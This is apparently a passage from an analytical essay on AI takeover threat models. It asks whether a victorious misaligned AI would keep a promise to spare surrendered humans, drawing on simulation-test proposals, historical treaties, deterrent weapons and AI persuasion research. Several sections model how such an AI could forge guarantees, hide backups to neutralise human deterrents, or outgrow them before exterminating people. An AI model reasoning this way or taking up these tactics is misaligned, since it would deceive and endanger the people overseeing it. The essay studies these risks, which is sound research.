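In the scoring example *g* is 1, so a 2 per cent chance of losing more than 50 points is enough to outweigh the gain. If the AI would gain only a billionth of its resources by killing people, as Christiano guessed, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a single point would be more than enough.

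*L* has to be a loss that the betrayal causes. An AI that has just won a war against its makers will already have alarmed any observers. If they would shun or attack it even if it spared the survivors, it loses nothing more by killing them.

Even a small risk from the survivors can change the result. Let *f* be the chance that people, if spared, build a rival AI that takes everything. Sparing them is worth 99(1 − *f*), so the gain from killing them rises from 1 to 1 + 99*f*. The AI can't lose more than the 100 points it has, which limits what any observer can threaten.

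| Chance that survivors build a rival (*f*) | Gain from betrayal | Loss needed if *n* is 2% | Lowest *n* that works if the AI would lose everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50 | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 75 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 99.5 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 6.0 | More than the AI has | 6.0% |
| 9% | 9.9 | More than the AI has | 9.9% |

If there is a 2 per cent chance that someone notices and responds, leaving the AI with nothing, its average loss is two points. A chance of just over 1 per cent that people will threaten the AI is enough to offset that loss. The small chance of being observed could therefore deter an AI that only wanted people's land, but not one that was even slightly afraid of them.

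### Rival AIs on Earth

A rival AI on the same planet would almost certainly notice if eight billion people disappeared, so *n* depends mostly on whether the rival would respond. Quite a small loss might deter the misaligned AI. But this deterrent requires surviving rivals, and an AI that had beaten all of them as well as humanity would have no reputation on Earth to protect.

Rivals might not object if an AI killed humanity. Some could want people alive to trade with or tax. But an AI that fears what humans might build next would be glad if someone else killed them, and it might treat the killer as a more useful partner than before. Such observers make *L* smaller and could make it negative.

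A rival that can hit back expects the AI to keep agreements with it for that reason, and the killing of people who couldn't hit back wouldn't change that expectation. The rival would learn how the AI behaves once the other side is helpless, which matters if the rival might fall behind before an agreement ends. The AI would therefore mainly lose long agreements and the trust of weaker systems. It could still make quick exchanges of goods with an equal.

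Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, gives a human example in *The case for AI property rights*. He argues that when the United States under Andrew Jackson broke its treaties with the Cherokee, other tribes took its offers less seriously, which made later wars costlier. Those tribes were in much the same position as the Cherokee.

### Copies and successors

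If an AI broke its promise to let humans survive, its copies would know, since some of them would have carried out the betrayal. They would have little reason to mind, because they want the same things. But an outsider who sees one copy break its word learns what the others would do in its place, so one betrayal could damage the dealings of a million copies. The possible damage therefore grows with the number of copies, while the gain from killing people doesn't grow in the same way.

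An AI that expects to become obsolete may want to spare humans so that successors with different goals learn that the strong leave the weak alone. But if it can shape its successors, it can build that restraint into them directly. If it can't, its example may have little influence on a successor that can tell its predecessor from a human and treat them differently. The AI could also break its promise and hide this by writing the only history its successors read.

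### Distant civilisations

An AI that spread through space might one day meet other agents. It could destroy the evidence that it had broken its promise, although the absence of its makers would raise questions. People could make discovery more likely by broadcasting the promise by radio before they surrendered, because the AI could not recall a signal already sent.

The delay is a bigger obstacle. If the AI valued each year one millionth less than the year before, a loss a hundred million years away would count for practically nothing, so only an extremely patient AI would care. The strangers might also not care how the AI had treated humans. A civilisation that evolved as humans did could identify with the victims, but an AI that had killed its own makers would probably not hold the same act against another. And by the time they met, both sides might be able to inspect each other's workings,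 which would tell them more than a record of what had happened to humans.

Some writers think that civilisations too far apart to communicate could still cooperate. In *acausal trade*, each party works out what the other would do and acts on the understanding that the other is reasoning in the same way. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, describes a version in which we cooperate with distant species that evolved roughly as we did, because we can say something about how such creatures think. Assadi accepts that two parties could deal like this if each could simulate the other in detail, but not if they are strangers, since one can always imagine another being that would punish whatever the first would reward. Filan thinks that evolved beings are easier to reason about than imaginary gods, and that few would evolve a specific wish to spoil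 such deals. Even if he's right, the AI would be guessing at the wishes of unknown parties, and nobody on Earth could check its guess.

### Overseers who may be running a test

An overseer simulating the AI would certainly learn of a betrayal. Human developers already test AI systems in artificial settings, but an AI capable of defeating humanity could probably recognise any such setting they can build now. *Message to Any Future AI*, by Alexey Turchin, proposes leaving messages that make a future AI unsure whether it is in a simulation, with an unknown number of levels, built to test its benevolence. Even if the AI discovered that one level was real, it would still be unsure about the next.

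*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) turns this into a detailed offer. If humanity somewhere builds a safe superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe, it then runs many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI, realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over. It watches what the AI does in each one. To pass, the AI has to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leave people alone, and rewrite itself so that it will not harm them for at least a billion years. It must do all this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets ten real planets, while one that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

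Let σ be the chance the AI assigns to being in such a test. If it values planets equally, it gives up one planet in the real world and gains ten in the test, so it should spare people when 10σ > 1 − σ, that is, when σ exceeds about 9 per cent. Matolcsi expects σ to be far higher, since there could be many more simulated takeovers than real ones.

Risk also changes this calculation. Suppose the AI hopes to win a billion planets, and leaving people alive adds a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all. The expected loss is 1,000 planets, so the AI would have to be 99 per cent sure it was in a test for a reward of ten planets to justify the risk. Letting the AI suppress rival projects reduces this danger, which is presumably why Matolcsi allows it. In the discussion under *Alignment by default*, an online essay about simulated AIs, one participant argues that a tiny chance of being in a simulation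 must be weighed against other tiny chances. People left alive might build another AI, or the delay in collecting the sun's energy might leave the AI exposed to aliens or a nearby supernova. This suggests that a more powerful AI would be more likely to spare people, because waiting would be less dangerous for it.

The proposal also depends on someone wanting to honour the offer. Wei Dai, commenting on Matolcsi's post, argues that people today can't bind their far richer descendants to do so. Matolcsi compares the offer to a child's solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his adult fortune on action figures, and thinks the adult would usually keep it. Dai answers that such a share would matter more to people who had found a use for every planet.

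Nate Soares doubts that the survivors would have enough resources for this trade. On one reading of quantum physics, chance events split the universe into branches, and humanity might succeed in some and fail in others. If success were 75 coin-flips away, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would contain survivors. He estimates that even if they traded their entire universe, they couldn't secure a single star for the humans in failed branches. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better, and Greenblatt adds that other evolved species might also offer resources, since they too would dislike extermination. He guesses that evolved life controls about half of all resources and that a hundred-millionth of the total would be enough.

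Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, notes that a victorious AI could run its own simulations, in which young AIs kill everyone and go unpunished. If humans succeed in one world in a thousand, the AI that wins in each of the others needs to run only a tenth as many simulations as those humans do to leave its younger self about 99 per cent confident that no human is testing it. Matolcsi replies that prizes take far more resources than simulations. Some humans would give many planets to save one Earth, and an AI that values planets equally would not offer more. He also doubts that the first AI to take over will reason as carefully as this exchange supposes. If he is right, though, that AI might never take the possibility of being simulated seriously.

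### Honest only in front of mechanics

Yudkowsky and Soares's used-car salesman, who is honest only with mechanics, also suggests an objection to relying on reputation. Their institute's research on programs that read each other's code includes a formal example. PrudentBot cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but defects against some that would cooperate with anyone. FairBot still cooperates with PrudentBot because it can prove that PrudentBot will cooperate in return, and this proof does not depend on how PrudentBot treats more trusting programs.

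An AI's reputation matters only to observers that can't read its intentions but can find out what it did, and there may be many of these. Although it is very hard to judge in advance whether an AI will keep a promise, even a fairly simple system could check afterwards whether humans are still alive. Similarly, a car salesman can't safely cheat a novice whose friends will see the car break down, even if none of them knows anything about engines.

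A selective cheat also has to be right about who is watching. If the AI betrays a party that it takes for helpless and friendless, and is wrong with probability ε, it gains *g* when it is right and loses *L* when it is wrong. Cheating pays only if

ε < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

If a misaligned AI would gain 1 by safely breaking a promise and lose 50 if it misjudged the risk, breaking promises is worthwhile only if it misjudges less than about one time in 51. If the gain is a billionth of its resources, it has to misjudge less than twice in a billion times. At that level, keeping every promise could serve it better than judging each case, just as a shopkeeper may find it easier to be honest with everybody.

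This is about the best answer the objection allows, but I don't think it defeats the objection. Humans who have surrendered are the clearest case of a helpless party that an AI is likely to meet, and it can search the whole planet for witnesses before it acts. The answer holds up when the AI gains almost nothing by killing them, but an AI that is afraid of people can accept a much larger chance of being wrong.

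### Barnett's case for shared institutions

A group of AIs might spare people to avoid damaging the rules that protect the AIs from one another. *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (Barnett, 2024) describes AIs that own property and sell their labour. An AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job and buy them. People would live on their investments and on older legal privileges such as pensions. Barnett thinks the AIs would leave people alone partly because they had inherited human customs, and partly because stealing from people would weaken the rule of law that their own plans depended on. Newer systems would eventually make each AI obsolete, so none would want to set a precedent for robbing obsolete agents. Trying to take over would also be dangerous, because the plot could fail and each new ally could expose it.

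Assadi applies the argument to people who do no useful work, whereas Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs will want to buy human labour. In his example, the other 49 American states could change the constitution to seize Alaska's property, worth roughly a trillion dollars, and would easily win a war. He argues that they don't because everyone else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing. After the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and industry from 1918, he told Filan, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

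Critics have attacked several steps:

- A commenter called Marcel D objects that one AI's theft hardly affects the general rule, so each has reason to steal before the others do. Barnett replies that ordinary laws would deal with a lone thief, and that robbing all of humanity would take a joint decision, in which the AIs would consider the precedent.
- Filan suggests that the AIs could draw the line at those who produce nothing. Assadi replies that any AI might end up on the wrong side of that line. If upgrades could keep AIs useful for ever, he adds, they might do the same for people, though Filan expects AIs to be easier to upgrade.
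- Some AIs might be sure of never becoming obsolete. Assadi thinks they would still fear something like a general strike by the weaker ones. Filan points out that they could kill the weaker AIs too and run copies of themselves on the captured machines, which human conquerors can't do. Assadi answers that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the victims might leave nothing to capture.
- Another commenter, alexherwix, compares people to farm animals, which humans treat badly because the animals have different needs and can't resist. Barnett replies that animals share no legal system with humans and can't make contracts.

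The threat of a strike by weaker AIs would deter theft less as people's income grew. Suppose the economy yields 100 a year, of which people receive 10 as owners and weaker AIs earn 40. If the strongest AIs took people's 10, they would lose by it only if the weaker AIs, now nervous, demanded over 25 per cent more for their work. If people received only 0.1, a rise of over 0.25 per cent would make the theft unprofitable. The comfortable retirement Barnett envisages for people would therefore give them something worth stealing, and the same institutions would protect poor humans more reliably than rich ones. A group of AIs might also take most of the wealth gradually, through taxes or changes in the law, which would cause less alarm than a massacre.

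Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI dominates everything, if AIs can coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules, or if they can settle on rules that protect only AIs. He personally estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a sudden explosion in AI abilities, the most likely route to a single dominant system. Joe Carlsmith observes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily by many different routes. Without that assumption, an AI's choice becomes much more complicated, and Barnett's reasons start to matter.

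These arguments carry less weight after a war. Assadi thinks AIs would be more likely to rob people if humanity suddenly met a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs than if the two had developed within the same companies and courts. An AI that has demanded humanity's surrender has already broken the law on a massive scale and drawn a clear line between humans and AIs. The winning AIs would need rules among themselves, but those rules could cover only what happens after the victory. Barnett's argument is therefore a reason to hope that an AI never demands surrender, but a much weaker reason to believe its promise of human survival if it does.

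### What people could know about the observers

Even if an AI has a reputation to lose, that reassures people only if they can tell that the observers exist, that they would punish a betrayal, and that the AI expects them to. Suppose people think it 60 per cent likely that strong rival AIs will outlast the war, 60 per cent likely that those rivals would punish a betrayal, and 50 per cent likely that the AI expects to lose more than it would gain. If nothing else would restrain the AI, its promise is 18 per cent likely to hold, so people with a 20 per cent chance of surviving a war should still fight.

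People deciding whether to surrender would also need to know what the observers object to. Suppose people have a 20 per cent chance of winning if they fight, and observers who object to the killing of humans would make a victorious AI spare them half the time. Surrender then gives a 50 per cent chance of survival. These observers would protect defeated fighters too, so resisting gives 20 per cent plus half of the remaining 80, or 60 per cent. With such observers, and leaving aside deaths in the fighting, resisting is always at least as safe as surrendering. Surrender would be safer only if the observers cared about the broken promise itself. Matolcsi's overseers mostly care about the killing, since they would reward the AI for keeping humans alive whether or not it had promised anything, and would reduce the reward for each person killed in the takeover.

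Rival AIs on Earth are the only observers people could question. Before the war ended, people could ask them whether they would break off relations with an AI that massacred humans. But the answer would be another promise from an AI, and once humans were dead, the rival would have no more reason to keep it than the killer had to keep its own. A promise to stop trading would be more believable than a promise to start a war, because the rival would give up less by keeping it.

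The AI could claim to fear distant civilisations or a hidden overseer, but so could an AI that planned to eliminate humanity. A genuine fear would restrain the AI even if nobody was there, but perhaps not for long. An AI that explored the solar system and found no sign of anyone might conclude that nobody was watching. The overseers Matolcsi describes would insist that the AI rewrite itself before it could find out, but humans would have no way to check whether it had.

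## Grants of resources and weapons to humans

Even when nobody else is watching, an AI may keep its promise if the people it spares could hurt it. It could leave them land, computers or weapons under the terms of surrender and call the gift irreversible. People could inspect the gift more easily than the AI's mind. But the AI would still be much stronger than them, and a stronger party can usually take back what it has given.

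### What a stronger party can give for good

Taking back a gift requires effort and may do damage, so a gift is effectively irreversible when the giver would lose more than it recovered by taking the gift back. The four kinds of things an AI could give people differ a good deal by this measure.

An AI cannot take back food, medicine or fuel once people have used them. Granting these supplies does not restrain it, though, because it has lost them whether or not it keeps its promise. Regular deliveries can even give the AI more power over people, because those who come to depend on them will suffer if the deliveries stop.

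Land, factories and money last longer, but a stronger party can seize them. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) mentions that in 1640 the English government took £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety, and many of the merchants went bankrupt. A giver can also make an asset lose most of its value by creating more of it. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number, but he sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. An AI could give people a tenth of the world's computers and then build a hundred times the original world total for itself, which would leave people with about a thousandth.

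An AI that gives people knowledge, such as the recipe for a vaccine, can take it back only by killing them. That does not protect them from an AI that already plans to kill them, and useful knowledge might give it another reason to do so. If people had a 0.5 per cent chance of building a rival that takes everything, and the AI's teaching raised that chance to 2 per cent, its gain from betrayal in the scoring example would double from about 1.5 points to 3.

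The last kind of grant gives humans the means to hurt the AI. It is the only kind that leaves the AI worse off after a betrayal than if it had made no grant.

An asset that the AI can seize back is in effect a loan. Suppose the AI gives people assets worth *G* points to it. If it keeps its promise, it ends up with 99 − *G*. If it kills everyone and recovers the assets, doing damage worth *k* points in the process, it ends up with 100 − *k*. Its gain from betrayal is therefore

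1 + *G* − *k*.

Without the grant, the AI would gain 1 point by betraying humans. If it granted them five points that it could recover at a loss of 0.2, it would gain 5.8 by betraying them, so a larger recoverable grant makes betrayal more tempting. A generous offer may also be a bad sign, because an AI that planned to eliminate humans could offer them half the planet and expect to have it back soon.

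### Hostages

Rulers used to secure treaties by exchanging hostages. Each might send a child to live at the other's court, so that each had something to lose by attacking. Schelling compared the nuclear standoff of the Cold War to such an exchange, with whole populations serving as hostages in their own countries.

The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in his 1983 article *Credible Commitments*. He distinguished commitments, which both sides make to protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to get ahead of the other. He observed that both appear mostly where someone has made a specialised investment that is hard to undo. For example, a supplier that builds a factory useful to only one customer will want that customer to put something at risk too.

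An economist who summarised Williamson's article rejected its argument because the holder of a hostage will kill it or return it according to which is better for the holder, whatever anyone said beforehand. This is a fair objection to many uses of hostages in business. It has less force when the betrayal is extermination, because people who are about to die lose nothing by retaliating. But it matters for smaller betrayals. If the AI took a tenth of the land it had promised, people who destroyed their hostage in response would have nothing left to protect the other nine-tenths, or themselves. An AI could therefore take a lot from them in small steps.

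People who surrendered to an AI would already be in its power, so an exchange of hostages would only require the AI to provide one. It is hard to say what the AI could offer, since it would have to put at risk something it couldn't duplicate or replace. It would also need some assurance that people wouldn't harm the hostage as long as the AI kept its promises.

### Why lenders came to trust the English Crown

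People who lent money to a king once faced much the same problem as humans relying on an AI's promise, since no court could make him repay. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 for a year at 10 per cent. When the year was up, he paid the interest but kept the principal. The Crown later lowered the rate to 8 per cent on its own authority, and repaid the lenders only in 1628. A better record would have made it easier to borrow again, but North and Weingast argue that reputation often fails to restrain rulers whose survival is in doubt, because they care little about future loans. An AI that had just won a war and still feared a rival might also care little about its reputation.

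After James II lost his throne in 1688, Parliament secured sole authority over new taxes and the right to audit the government's spending. The king could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent or dismiss judges who ruled against him. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade and 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to believe the government's promises.

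They give two reasons why later kings, though still powerful, kept to the rules. Parliament's side had already dethroned Charles I and James II, so the threat of removal was credible. The king also gained by cooperating. In return for its new powers, Parliament agreed to raise enough tax to pay for the government, which allowed William III to fight a major war against France.

The ability to resist was essential. North and Weingast think that the opposition to the earlier Stuart kings would probably have failed if the Crown had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did. According to *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, the resistance that year included a Dutch army, which landed with William on 5 November, and parts of James's army defected before any battle. A limit on a ruler therefore makes his promises credible only if someone can do him serious harm when he ignores it. Laws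 and audits help people agree on what counts as a breach, but they add little if nobody can punish one.

A ruler can also escape a limit by finding a substitute for whatever his opponents control. In the 1630s, new customs revenue almost made Charles I solvent, which would have let him survive without calling Parliament. Medieval kings who had been careful to repay their lenders sometimes robbed them once a richer source of loans appeared.

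Historians dispute how much changed in 1688. According to *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), critics argue that the most important reforms came earlier and that interest rates did not fall sharply afterwards. By North and Weingast's own figures, the government was still paying 14 per cent interest in March 1694. But historians mainly disagree about when the Crown's promises became credible and which reforms were responsible, and neither question affects the need for someone who can resist the ruler.

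Stasavage (2002) argues in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* that giving several groups a veto can make a government's promises more credible, depending on the partisan interests in the society. If an AI gave a veto to a council of people who had helped it win, its members might use it to protect only themselves.

### The Black Hills

The Sioux had a written guarantee and a veto, and they eventually won in court. Justice Harry Blackmun set out the history in a 1980 Supreme Court opinion, which FindLaw reproduces.

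The United States and the Sioux concluded the Treaty of Fort Laramie on 29 April 1868, after a war in which Sioux forces under Red Cloud had fought to keep settlers off their land. The treaty reserved a large territory, including the Black Hills of present-day South Dakota, for the "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Sioux. No sale of any part would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. But only the United States Army could keep settlers out, so the Sioux depended on the United States to enforce its own promise.

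For a few years the army turned trespassers away. Then prospectors began to arrive in search of gold. In September 1874 General Philip Sheridan ordered his troops to stop them, but said he would support settlement if Congress ended the treaty rights. A government commission offered $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year in rent. The Sioux leaders, who knew about the minerals, would not sell for less than $70 million. By November 1875 President Grant had secretly decided that the army should stop resisting the miners.

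In December the government ordered Sioux hunters to return to the reservation by the end of January, although the treaty allowed them to hunt where they were and the winter made the journey impossible. The army then went after them. The Sioux defeated George Custer's forces at the Little Bighorn on 25 June 1876, but those who later surrendered lost their weapons and horses and depended on government rations to survive.

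The treaty had promised rations for four years, and Congress had kept paying for them after that. In August 1876 it voted to stop unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. A second commission arrived in September with an agreement already written, and about 10 per cent of the adult men signed it. Congress made the agreement law on 28 February 1877. The rations were a grant of the first kind, and Congress used them as leverage to take back the Black Hills, a grant of the second kind.

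The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a special act in 1920. They filed their claim in 1923 and lost in 1942. In 1974 a commission that Congress had set up for such claims decided that the United States owed them just compensation, but the next year the Court of Claims ruled that the 1942 defeat barred the constitutional claim. Congress had to pass another act in 1978 before the court could consider it afresh. The Sioux won there in 1979, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision on 30 June 1980.

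Counsel Stack's *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979) gives the judgment as $17,553,484, plus interest of 5 per cent a year on $17,103,484 from the day of the 1877 act. The interest was simple, so it added about $855,000 a year. By June 1980 it came to some $88 million, for a total of roughly $106 million, although PBS (2011) gives the sum set aside as $102 million. With annual compounding, the debt would have been about $2.6 billion.

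Even if an official in 1877 had foreseen the award, it would have been far too small and too late a deterrent to make the treaty binding. If the government could earn 5 per cent a year on its savings, he could have paid the whole award by setting aside about $680,000 on the day of the act, which is 4 per cent of what the court later decided the land was worth.

The Sioux have refused the money, saying that the land was never for sale and that accepting payment would amount to selling it. The fund has grown with interest. Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts it at more than $2 billion, while Nauman (2025) reports that the amount isn't public and that people guess it is over $1 billion. Perez (2026) reports in *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal* that all nine tribal nations in South Dakota voted in June 2026 to develop a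 bill that would return federal land in the Black Hills.

An AI might have less to gain from breaking a promise than the United States did, but that gain can change. The Black Hills did not seem worth taking in 1868, but they did a few years later. A penalty large enough to deter an AI at the time of a surrender might be too small if the AI later found a new use for the Earth or a new reason to fear people.

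### Five things an AI could hand over

A grant is useful after a betrayal only if people can hold it, understand it, rely on it and use it in time. The grants that an AI seems most likely to offer differ in which of these conditions they meet.

| Grant | Could people hold it? | Could they understand it? | Could they be sure it works? | Could they use it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Only while the AI allows it | Yes | Yes, if air and climate stay the same | It is no use in an attack |
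| Computing hardware | Only while the AI allows it | Not if the AI designed it | Only in part | Only if it already runs a defence |
| A distant settlement | Yes, if nothing can catch it | Perhaps not | Not for many years | They wouldn't need to act |
| A veto over the AI's power supply | Until the AI finds another supply | Yes | Yes, by testing it | If stored power runs out soon enough |
| A weapon that could destroy the AI | If it is well hidden or widely spread | Yes, if people built it | Only if they know where the AI is | If it survives the first attack |

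The AI could make the land it gave people useless without invading it, since its factories could poison the air or its solar collectors could block the light. Computers might be more valuable than land if people used them to run their own AI for protection. But people would have to trust that AI, and it would be the rival the first AI feared. They would also have to worry that the first AI had built a remote off-switch into the chips.

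Patell and Guest suggest increasing a state's deposit as its economy grows, so that the deposit doesn't become trivial. An AI could similarly owe people a fixed share of every new chip, but each delivery would then depend on the AI's decision to continue.

**A distant settlement.** People whom the AI let leave in a spacecraft would get beyond its reach only if their ship travelled about as fast as anything the AI could launch, or if the AI lost track of them. If they left at 1 per cent of the speed of light, and the AI changed its mind fifty years later, a craft sent after them at 10 per cent would catch them in less than six years. They would probably need the AI's help to build a fast enough ship, and they couldn't be sure it worked until long after they had left.

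If such a settlement survived, it would keep humanity from dying out and might also protect the people left on Earth. An AI that wanted to kill everyone to prevent a rival AI would gain little by killing only those on Earth, because the settlers could still build one and would now have a reason to. But an AI that feared a rival would be unlikely to let anyone leave.

A human veto over the AI's electricity supply is the grant most like Parliament's control of taxes. Engineers understand power stations, and they could test the veto by switching off part of the supply and watching which machines stopped. The veto would fail if the AI could seize the stations and restart them before its stored power ran out, or if it had generators that nobody knew about. An AI could also escape the veto by building its own solar farms, much as Charles I nearly escaped Parliament's control through customs revenue.

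People already have nuclear weapons that they designed and tested themselves, so the most useful weapons grant might be for the AI to let them keep those. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that a clever enough designer could make a safeguard easy to bypass, and that risk would apply to a new weapon designed by the AI. Knowing where to aim is a harder problem, because if the AI had ten sites and people knew of only nine, it could start again from the tenth.

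### How large a loss would deter the AI

The test is the same as for outside observers. If people would successfully retaliate with probability *p* and the AI would then lose *L* points, the threat outweighs the one-point gain from breaking its promise when *pL* > 1. Retaliation succeeds only if people still hold the weapon, know how to use it and act in time, and the weapon works. If these four conditions are independent and equally likely, *p* is the probability of any one of them raised to the fourth power.

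| Loss from retaliation (*L*) | *p* must be more than | Each of the four must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 56% |
| 50 | 2% | 38% |
| 100 | 1% | 32% |

If people have an even chance on each count, *p* is about 6 per cent and the loss has to be more than 16 points, which is a great deal of damage but much less than destroying the AI. If the AI also sees a 5 per cent chance that survivors will build a rival, it gains about six points by killing them, and the loss has to be more than 95 points, nearly everything it has. If the gain were only a billionth of its resources, almost any weapon that might work would be enough to deter it.

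Whether the AI is deterred depends on its own estimate of these numbers, but people deciding whether to surrender have to rely on theirs. An AI with hidden backups could let people keep a weapon that they wrongly believed could ruin it, so its promise would look binding when it was not.

### Deterring the AI without controlling it

A grant of resources or weapons binds the AI only if people could use it to do the AI more harm than the AI would gain by killing them, even after the AI had done its best to stop them. But an AI that left people this ability could no longer kill them with impunity, and they needed its promise only because it could do so. If people surrendered on these terms, the result would be closer to an armistice. It might seem that a dominant AI would never agree to this, and that an AI that did agree would not be dominant enough for its promise to matter.

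This is partly right, but a weapon can make extermination unprofitable without letting people run the world. Suppose people would have a 50 per cent chance of doing 20 points of damage after a betrayal. Killing them would then be worth 90 points to the AI. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the weapon will be fired without a betrayal, by accident or because some group seizes it. Sparing people would then be worth 98 points, which is one less than if they were unarmed but eight more than killing them, and the AI would still control almost everything.

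More generally, let *a* be the chance that people fire even though the AI has kept its promise. The weapon deters the AI when (*p* − *a*)*L* > 1, and the AI prefers this arrangement to a fight when *aL* < 9.

| Damage the weapon can do (*L*) | *p* must exceed *a* by more than | Largest *a* the AI would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 percentage points | Any |
| 20 | 5 percentage points | 45% |
| 50 | 2 percentage points | 18% |
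| 100 | 1 percentage point | 9% |

A weapon that could destroy the AI would deter it even if the weapon were unlikely to work, but the AI would accept only a small risk of its misuse. A less destructive weapon has to be more reliable, but people could safely spread it among more groups. Suppose that each group has a 10 per cent chance of retaliating after a betrayal and a 0.5 per cent chance of firing wrongly, and that one group is enough to do the full damage. With ten groups, the chance of retaliation, *p*, is 65 per cent and the chance of wrongful firing, *a*, is about 5 per cent. With fifty, *p* is over 99 per cent but *a* is 22 per cent. The AI would accept fifty groups if the weapon did 20 points of damage, but not if it did 100. People would reduce *a* most by choosing weapons that could survive a surprise attack, because their holders could then wait until they were sure the AI had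 betrayed them.

People could try to use such a weapon to demand more than their lives, but they would have trouble making the threat credible, because firing the weapon would probably provoke the AI into killing them. Similarly, a small nuclear state can deter a superpower from conquering it but can't dictate the superpower's policy. For the same reason, the weapon would do little to protect people's freedom or their share of resources.

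The greatest weakness of a limited deterrent is that the AI can outgrow it. Suppose people can destroy a fifth of the AI's assets on the day of the surrender, and the AI doubles its assets every year by building where their weapons can't reach. During the fifth year, the share they can destroy falls below a hundredth, and even certain retaliation no longer outweighs the one-point gain from killing them. If the gain is a billionth of the AI's resources, the deterrent lasts until the twenty-eighth year. An eliminator that expected this could accept the weapon and wait.

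Patell and Guest think even a temporary guarantee could be valuable to states, because weaker ones could use the time to negotiate a new order or catch up. Humans would find it much harder to catch up with an AI, and trying might alarm it. They might do better to insist that the AI keep a fixed share of the machinery it most needs within range of their weapons. If it began building elsewhere, they could treat that as a breach while they could still do enough damage to deter it. This would work only if they could see what it was building, and an AI that wanted to escape the deterrent would start with whatever was easiest to hide.

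## How humans could be convinced without good grounds

An AI that can hide what it is building may also be able to hide that its guarantees are fake. A guarantee, such as a weapon left in human hands or an inspection of the AI's code, ends human resistance only if people believe in it. If an AI that plans to eliminate humanity can make people believe in a fake guarantee, it gets the full benefit of a real one without giving anything up.

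### What a forged guarantee is worth

In the scoring example, an eliminator gets 99 points if people stand down for a promise that binds it and 100 if they stand down for one that doesn't. Suppose a real guarantee and a good fake would each end the resistance with chance *c*, and the fake takes *k* more points of effort to produce. The real one is worth 90 + 9*c* and the fake is worth 90 + 10*c* − *k*, so the AI prefers the fake when

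*k* < *c*.

AIs that fear people are the most likely to forge a guarantee. If *c* is 80 per cent, the AI would spend up to 0.8 points on forgery. If it also saw a 5 per cent chance of survivors building a rival, it would spend up to 4.8, because sparing people would be worth only about 94 to it. If killing everyone would gain it only a billionth of its resources, forgery would hardly be worth the effort, and an AI that knew how to bind itself might as well do so.

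Claims about the AI's own mind, such as a sense of honour or a fear of distant observers, are the easiest to fake because they consist only of words. A deterrent weapon is harder to fake because people can test it, though hidden backups of the AI could make it harmless. If people would accept any one of five guarantees, an eliminator would offer whichever it could fake best. Suppose instead that they required all five, and that an eliminator had a 20 per cent chance of faking each while a promise-keeper had an 80 per cent chance of providing each. The promise-keeper would succeed about 33 per cent of the time and the eliminator about 0.03 per cent. These figures assume that the five checks fail independently, but an AI that controlled the inspectors' instruments might defeat them all at once.

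### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British volunteers rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

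The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and had strong incentives, including the chance to win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
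| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but it made little difference. When the researchers slowed the AI to about 50 words a message and a minute and a half per reply, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed. Listeners' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

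In the fourth experiment, each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

### From a donation to a surrender

This result shows that an AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think, but it shows much less about whether an AI could talk people into disarming. The listeners gave pennies they had just received to a well-known charity, at the suggestion of a partner who gained nothing by it. People who disarmed would be risking their lives on an enemy's word, and others would be arguing against it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, also doubts that donations of a fraction of a pound reveal much about larger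 ones. Linch's best guess is that AI's persuasive ability in the broad sense lies between that of a median person and a median professional.

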